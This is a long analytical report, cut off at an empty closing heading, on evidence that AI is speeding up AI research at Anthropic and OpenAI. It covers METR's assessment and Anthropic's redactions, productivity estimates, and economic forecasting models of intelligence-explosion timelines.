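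METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

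Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI would then save 24% of the total time, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 10%.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found some sign of this pattern. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. No reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted. Some developers also let an agent work on one task while they did another, so the hours they recorded for a task were hard to interpret. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for these reasons, although it treats the speed-up as real.

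METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of people's sessions with coding agents. For seven of its technical staff in January 2026, it estimated that the agent made assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher who did the analysis considers these figures a loose upper limit on the true gain, because people use agents where they help most and do some tasks only because they now take little effort.

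### From lines of code to research output

Measured output avoids some of the problems with self-reports. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon study, tried to work out what that means for research. Kwa's starting point is a standard formula from economics:

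research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of research time that went to coding before AI, which Kwa assumes was half. If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Output grows less than code because code is only one part of research, and additional code is worth less when thinking and experiments don't keep up.

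One objection is that researchers wouldn't keep dividing their time as before. They might write code in a sixth of their time and use the rest to think, or they might solve more of their problems with code. Kwa therefore used a more general formula that allows for different degrees of substitution between code and other work, and assumed that researchers divide their time as productively as they can. An eightfold increase in code then implies the following:

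| How well code can replace other work | Speed of writing code | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| Moderately (the simple formula) | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| Well | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The answer hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because the amount of code is already known. If code can't replace much, researchers would have written eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also have freed most of their coding time for other things. If code can replace a lot, they would have moved most of their time to coding, so a much smaller gain in speed would explain the same increase.

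The result is more sensitive to the share of research that was originally coding. The simple formula gives 1.9 times if that share was 30% instead of half, and 4.3 times if it was 70%. Kwa acknowledges that this share is quite uncertain.

The eightfold figure may also overstate the increase in useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4 times and research output has grown 2.1 times. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might make code 1.5 times as wordy and that half of what remains after adjusting for this might be nearly worthless, which would reduce the growth in research output to about 1.6 times. Much of the new code may also go into products rather than research.

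Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. This is a good argument against wordiness but a weaker one against low-value code, which people are likely to produce more of as coding gets easier.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. The estimate excludes help with work other than coding, so the true productivity gain could be higher. The effect on overall progress should still be smaller than the productivity gain.

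### Why insiders' answers can be biased either way

Staff at an AI company have reasons to overstate how much its models help them, but they can also have reasons to understate it, depending on what they are asked. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company used the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research, so a yes would have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the risk was low.

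METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic opened the survey by explaining that it would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also asked the five people who had given more worrying answers, but not the others, to clarify what they meant.

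After these conversations, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of such automation.

Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because employees can't share confidential results and reviewers depend on the company's permission. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the survey but didn't, and METR published the review without redactions. Anthropic did redact key evidence from METR's later assessment of research at the company, so readers can't fully judge METR's conclusion.

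Anthropic's incentives also make its figures on code harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) noted that the company published them while it was preparing to go public and urging the whole industry to pause AI development. Rapid acceleration makes the company look more valuable to investors and a pause look more urgent, so Anthropic had two reasons to choose a striking number. The number could still be accurate, but these incentives give more weight to Amodei's estimate of 15–20%, because the head of a company that sells coding models has little reason to understate what they do.

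Respondents to METR's 2026 survey predicted that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI, up from 2 times in March 2026. METR wants to survey them again, which would show whether their later reports match their predictions, but not whether either is accurate.

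## Measurements made inside AI companies

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can compare what the staff report with the company's own records. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

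Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR runs on donations and accepts no pay for such work. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

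METR's access was extensive but limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. For those models, METR had to rely on Anthropic's test scores.

### Comparing progress before and after October 2025

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. METR compared how quickly scores on it rose before and after October 2025:

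acceleration = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gives the later slope on METR's chart as 29 points a year. METR's estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, so the earlier slope must have been about 15. In the year after October 2025, then, Anthropic's models gained nearly as much as they would have gained in two years at the old pace.

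The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about the spread of task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, a small difference in its score can reflect a large difference in capability. The index is therefore least precise for the newest models, which largely determine the later slope.

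### Why unreleased models change the picture

A single large improvement can look like a lasting acceleration when there are few models after the break. Suppose a company finishes five models at three-month intervals, and its underlying progress is a steady 15 points a year. The third model gains an extra 8 points because the company made it much larger, and the later models keep that advantage. A straight line fitted to the five scores would rise about 25 points a year, and an analyst would wrongly report a 1.6-fold acceleration.

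Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff were using by March 2026, might have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support this explanation. After a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate again, but the newer unreleased models kept improving faster than that, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

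However, there are few unreleased models, and some may add little information. Two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by less than two points, so dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. In dprkay's redrawn charts, the data also fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller but still lasting acceleration, to 1.63 times the old slope.

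For an unreleased model, the relevant date is when most employees could first use it. Dating older models by public release and newer ones by internal access would shorten the apparent time between them and make the trend line too steep.

### The lower figure with other developers' models

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Because the index fits all models and benchmarks together, other companies' results can also change the scores of Anthropic's models. METR suggests that the gap may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier capabilities, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may understate its acceleration.

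In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic may instead have accelerated because it gained from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index rose 90% faster after April 2024, around the time that companies began training models to reason at length. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had then doubled the rate of progress a second time, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by about a factor of two.

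METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about 2026. Continued fast progress at Anthropic doesn't settle that disagreement, because OpenAI also kept its faster pace after 2024. A second increase in Anthropic's slope would be harder to explain with reasoning training alone.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

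METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate and everything else 0.2 times. METR considers this split very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because it worked inside Anthropic and could look at the company's compute figures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Mythos Preview, raised the possibility that an unusually large training run had produced a temporary jump, but found no reliable compute figures to test it.

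The interviews are less conclusive. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

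METR also found that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so mainly by helping people do their work.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended heavily on the removed material. The findings did depend heavily on it, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In some cases METR couldn't clearly describe what was missing without revealing it.

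Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could help competitors, is plausible, since learning which methods work saves experiment compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. They leave readers able to check some conclusions much better than others:

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check |
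|---|---|
| Index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The published chart and the public models, but not the tests of unreleased ones |
| Faster growth in training compute isn't the cause | Only outsiders' rough estimates of Anthropic's compute |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | Almost nothing, because Anthropic removed the main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Almost nothing, because Anthropic removed the analysis |

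*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the last conclusion, which matters a great deal to forecasters because they need to know whether the acceleration will continue. They have to trust METR on this conclusion without being able to check it themselves.

The full data might not settle these questions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. The METR team wasn't unanimous about the twofold estimate. But if Anthropic had published the evidence, other analysts could have interpreted it themselves, as dprkay did with the chart.

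METR also acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It still criticized these redactions, writing that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company responds to growing risks, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

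- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The policy therefore covers AI that speeds up research without fully automating it. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

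In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had substantially sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

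From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure but also with 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

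By early November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that the company has already crossed it. METR's central estimate is a doubling, and it attributes most of the increase to AI.

The case is less clear than that, partly because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. For the policy's purpose, METR's comparison overstates the acceleration if Anthropic had a slow stretch in that period, and understates it if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, as Anthropic's staff reported.

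The policy is also unclear about how much of the doubling AI must cause. If the rate of progress doubles and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to only 1.8 times its old level. Cotra's conclusion follows if AI only has to be the main cause, but not if it has to produce the whole doubling. Even if everyone agreed on the definition, the current evidence couldn't show whether the threshold has been met, because METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and plausible values range from 1.3 to 3. The word "expects" somewhat supports Cotra's conclusion, since Anthropic could meet the first condition before it had measured a doubling.

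### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

OpenAI has published more data about how its researchers use AI, but no outside assessment of the overall pace of progress. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

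A follow-up in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, put the median at $2,400. Rising use shows that researchers find agents worth running, but not how much more research they complete. OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher had reached a record, but cautions that researchers had much more compute.

The most useful figure in the November report is the success rate on real research tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By May, the best models already had an even chance of completing tasks of 16 hours or more in METR's time-horizon tests. The two measurements used different models and graders, but the gap suggests that a researcher's ordinary work is much harder for agents than self-contained tasks that a computer can score.

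The doubling from 23% to 46% doesn't mean that OpenAI's research doubled in speed. It may not measure the agents' improvement accurately either, because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An even mix of the two would average 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the mix, the average would be 63%, even if the agents had not improved at either task. The September report shows a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring. But researchers were also delegating longer and more complex work, which could hide some of the improvement.

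The grading adds further uncertainty. In September, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. If agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 30, and the outcome of the other 30 is unclear, this method gives a success rate of 57% (40 out of 70). Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate also depends on whether it counts tasks where a human helped.

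OpenAI's data also show how a company moves compute between models. In August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and computing capacity for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Capacity for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A forecaster who assumed that the restriction would leave chips idle would have greatly overestimated the slowdown.

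### What companies publish and what inspectors can check

When a company publishes its figures, outsiders can challenge the conclusions it draws from them. Kwa (2026), for example, used Anthropic's count of merged code to estimate a much smaller gain in research output. But each company chooses its own measures, so their results are hard to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI sorted them by length, so this figure doesn't show whether Claude was ahead of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether each task had succeeded.

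Companies have started to publish more fundamental measurements. In November OpenAI released the trend in its models' pre-training loss, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss can help predict how strong a model will be after pre-training, and it doesn't depend on judging whether an agent finished a task. But it doesn't measure anything models learn in reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of their ability to write code and solve scientific problems. If AI sped up progress mainly in reinforcement learning, the loss curve would hardly show it.

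Inspectors can examine information that companies won't publish and catch misleading public summaries, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic invites them because compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to release, so evaluators should see it and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In METR's assessment, readers got the conclusions but little of the evidence.

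The company can also limit what inspectors check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented figures on how the company allocates its compute and measures of AI-led research and human oversight. In it, Anthropic promised that outside evaluators would monitor metrics like these. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

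## Models that turn the inputs into a forecast

Measurements of chips, algorithms and research labor don't give a date on their own. The simplest way to get one is to guess how much effective compute an ability requires, then work out how long current trends will take to reach it:

years to wait = log(required effective compute / today's effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose an AI that could replace a researcher needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. The wait is four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 2.7 years if it grows thirtyfold. An error in the estimated requirement can change the forecast much more than an error in the growth rate. If the true requirement is a million times higher than estimated, the wait at tenfold growth is ten years instead of four.

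### Guessing the requirement

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the compute needed to train an AI with human abilities. The low estimate, about 10^24 FLOP, was the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years (10^9 seconds), assuming about 10^15 operations per second. The high estimate, about 10^41 FLOP, covered all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Between them were estimates for training a neural network about as large as a brain. Cotra gave each estimate a probability and combined them with trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the resulting median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, was 2050.

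The weak step is inferring ability from computation. Nobody knows whether a neural network learns as much from 10^24 operations as a brain does. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as many operations and didn't produce a model that could replace an adult worker. The estimates of the computation needed also span 17 orders of magnitude, or 17 years of growth at tenfold a year, so the forecast date depended heavily on the probabilities Cotra chose.

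Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, starts from a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, rather than from a comparison with brains. The amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest possible value also measures how much evidence each token gives a judge trying to tell the model's text from a person's. If the excess is 0.01, an ideal judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs ln(10)/0.01, or about 230 tokens. If a human expert needs 50 times as much text, the model can pass for human over about 11,500 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper. Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that a model whose papers experts couldn't tell from real ones could probably do research, so the compute needed to reach that loss should be an upper limit on the compute needed to do research.

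But a model might be able to write a convincing paper without being able to make the discovery it describes, and it might be useful in research long before its writing could fool an expert. The factor of 50 is also a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If the excess loss is inversely proportional to compute^0.15, a model needs about 100 times more compute to pass for human in text twice as long.

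The most widely read forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It estimates gains of about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms, plus further gains from tools and post-training. The total is about five orders of magnitude between 2023 and 2027, similar to the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size could plausibly produce an AI researcher by 2027. Aschenbrenner based the growth rates on data, but not the scale of school ages. Equal steps in effective compute may not produce equal steps on that scale, and a model may not gain all the skills of a given age together.

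### How research effort produces better algorithms

Aschenbrenner and Cotra both extended algorithmic progress as a trend of its own. A forecast built that way can't show what happens if companies run short of experiment compute, or if AI starts to do the research. For that, forecasters borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

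yearly growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and research effort stays constant. If efficiency takes one year to double, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, research effort has to keep growing. In the long run,

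growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

with both growth rates measured in logarithms. The ratio λ/β is the return to research: the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

The same ratio matters if AI takes over the research. Each doubling of efficiency could then let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the return to research is above 1, that extra effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress speeds up even without more chips. Many writers call this a software intelligence explosion. If the return is below 1, progress slows.

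### If experiment compute is the only effort

Forecasters disagree about what research effort consists of. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, count only experiment compute, which lets them calculate what a compute slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They start from the assumption that the horizon depends on effective compute:

growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

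Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Next, they replace the growth of algorithms with λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the result is

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates, so s must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. For example, if a company's compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, which is half the growth in logarithms, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

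Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to test whether s is constant. Models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for how developers balanced model size and data. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

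The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. On that projection, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. The model then predicts a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

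These delays follow from the premise that only compute limits research, so they aren't evidence for it. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their premise rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. They also checked what happens when research effort includes people:

research effort = experiment compute^(1 − α) × labor^α

Kwa applied this formula to code and other work. An earlier estimate of α for OpenAI is about 0.67, and the company's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With those values, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, which is close to 50%.

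The similarity depends on labor growing slowly. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and AI agents increase effective labor tenfold a year, the same formula implies that halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. The projected delays are therefore most useful as a forecast for a world in which AI adds little to research labor.

### From doubled progress to labor uplift

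METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI already contributes a lot. In November 2026, Cotra used a similar model to work out how much labor uplift the doubling would require.

If AI hasn't made training compute grow faster, the whole speed-up must come from better algorithms. When compute and algorithms each contribute half of normal progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (of the two units now needed, compute still supplies half a unit and algorithms supply one and a half). If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

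Researchers also need experiment compute to find compute multipliers. If labor and experiment compute count equally (α = 0.5), progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labor. To make it 2 to 3 times as fast, labor uplift must be 2² to 3², or 4 to 9. More generally, the required uplift is the speed-up in algorithms raised to the power 1/α, so a tighter compute limit raises it steeply:

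| Weight of labor (α) | Uplift for algorithms to improve 2× as fast | Uplift for 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8× | 5.2× |
| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 4× | 9× |
| One-third | 8× | 27× |

Even these figures apply only when the acceleration begins. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is about 10 after several months. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. It differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

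Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 12 in October, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. This is weak support, because such self-reports have often been too high. Kwa estimated only about 2.5 from the company's code. With equal weights, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's plausible range. Kwa used data from before the summer and counted only help with coding, so both estimates could be right, but only if uplift rose very quickly between them.

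### The AI Futures Model

Cotra's calculation describes the present, so a forecaster who wants a date also has to model how the uplift will grow. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and Epoch AI's later GATE model both divide AI research into many tasks and assume that AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. Both still base the final compute requirement on the brain. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

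The AI Futures Project replaced the brain with benchmarks. Its AI Futures Model, introduced in December 2025, has three stages:

- **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's time horizon until it reaches a length at which, in the forecaster's judgment, AI could replace a company's programmers. Along the way, growth in chips and staff can slow, AI can speed up the research, and each doubling of the horizon can become easier or harder than the last.
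- **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research. Progress speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, and in others progress stalls until companies add more compute.

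The project runs the model many times with different parameter values. It has data for only some of the parameters and describes its values for the rest as intuitive guesses. The time horizon needed to replace programmers is among the hardest to guess, so by August 2026 the project also used two other measures for the first stage: how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment implies a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. (Counting AI's 80% share in logarithms gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, while simple addition gives 1.8.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive set of forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

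They responded by discarding the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate, and by comparing the rest with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | What it assumes or extends | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
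| Uplift per index point | The growing amount of research speed-up that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | A feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

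The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's staff, so one error could shift several dates at once. Davidson's model also assumes the feedback loop, whose strength is disputed.

The February date needs the most caution. If fewer than 4% of simulations reach the required acceleration, the filtered forecast comes from runs with unusual parameter values. Those values may be right, but if the true acceleration is nearer 1.3, the filter has kept the wrong runs. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May. This gave later dates, because the speedup was growing faster in the typical run that reached 1.7 in November.

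### Whether compute limits the feedback

The case for later dates is mostly that experiments would slow progress. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the researchers interviewed said the time it takes to run experiments would limit progress if cognitive labor became abundant. One said tasks were already waiting for chips, so adding many more AI researchers wouldn't speed up progress enormously.

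How tight this limit is depends on how well labor can substitute for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort in a form that allows any degree of substitution:

research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ is compute's share, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the equation reduces to the simpler formula that Cotra used. When σ is below 1, adding labor can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. For example, with equal weights and σ = 0.5, multiplying labor by 10 multiplies research effort by 1.8, and even unlimited labor would only double it.

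A ceiling that low would be hard to reconcile with METR's estimate, which would require AI to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If AI caused most of the doubling at Anthropic, labor must be able to replace experiments more easily than such a ceiling implies, at least for now. METR's attribution to AI is therefore as important to this dispute as the doubling itself, but Anthropic redacted the main evidence for that attribution.

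Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should shift toward whichever gets cheaper. Their estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, partly because nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

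If experiments don't have to keep getting larger, a strict compute limit is hard to reconcile with recent history. By OpenAI's figures, the power capacity of its computing roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than its staff grew. If research needed compute and researchers in fixed proportions, researchers should by now be the scarce input, and extra AI labor should help a great deal before compute became scarce again. But if each experiment has to be several times larger than last year's, a company can triple its compute and still run no more experiments. Some algorithmic gains also appear only in larger training runs, which would strengthen the compute limit.

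Ege Erdil, one of the creators of GATE, has long argued that research needs experiments as well as thinking, and expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but that forecast covers the whole economy, so it doesn't directly contradict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The 20% estimate does conflict with forecasts from members of the AI Futures Project, who give a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

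Researchers at Forethought expect a stronger feedback loop. In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers grew, which implies a return to research above 1. They considered fixed compute one of the two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion. In a later Forethought analysis, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that AI able to automate all AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. That range already accounts for scarce experiment compute, and it is wide because little is known about the effect.

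Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls METR's findings a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that. A large speed-up today shows that AI labor is useful alongside human researchers. It is weaker evidence about whether each later gain will be enough to produce the next one when the number of chips is fixed.

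### The least-known parameters

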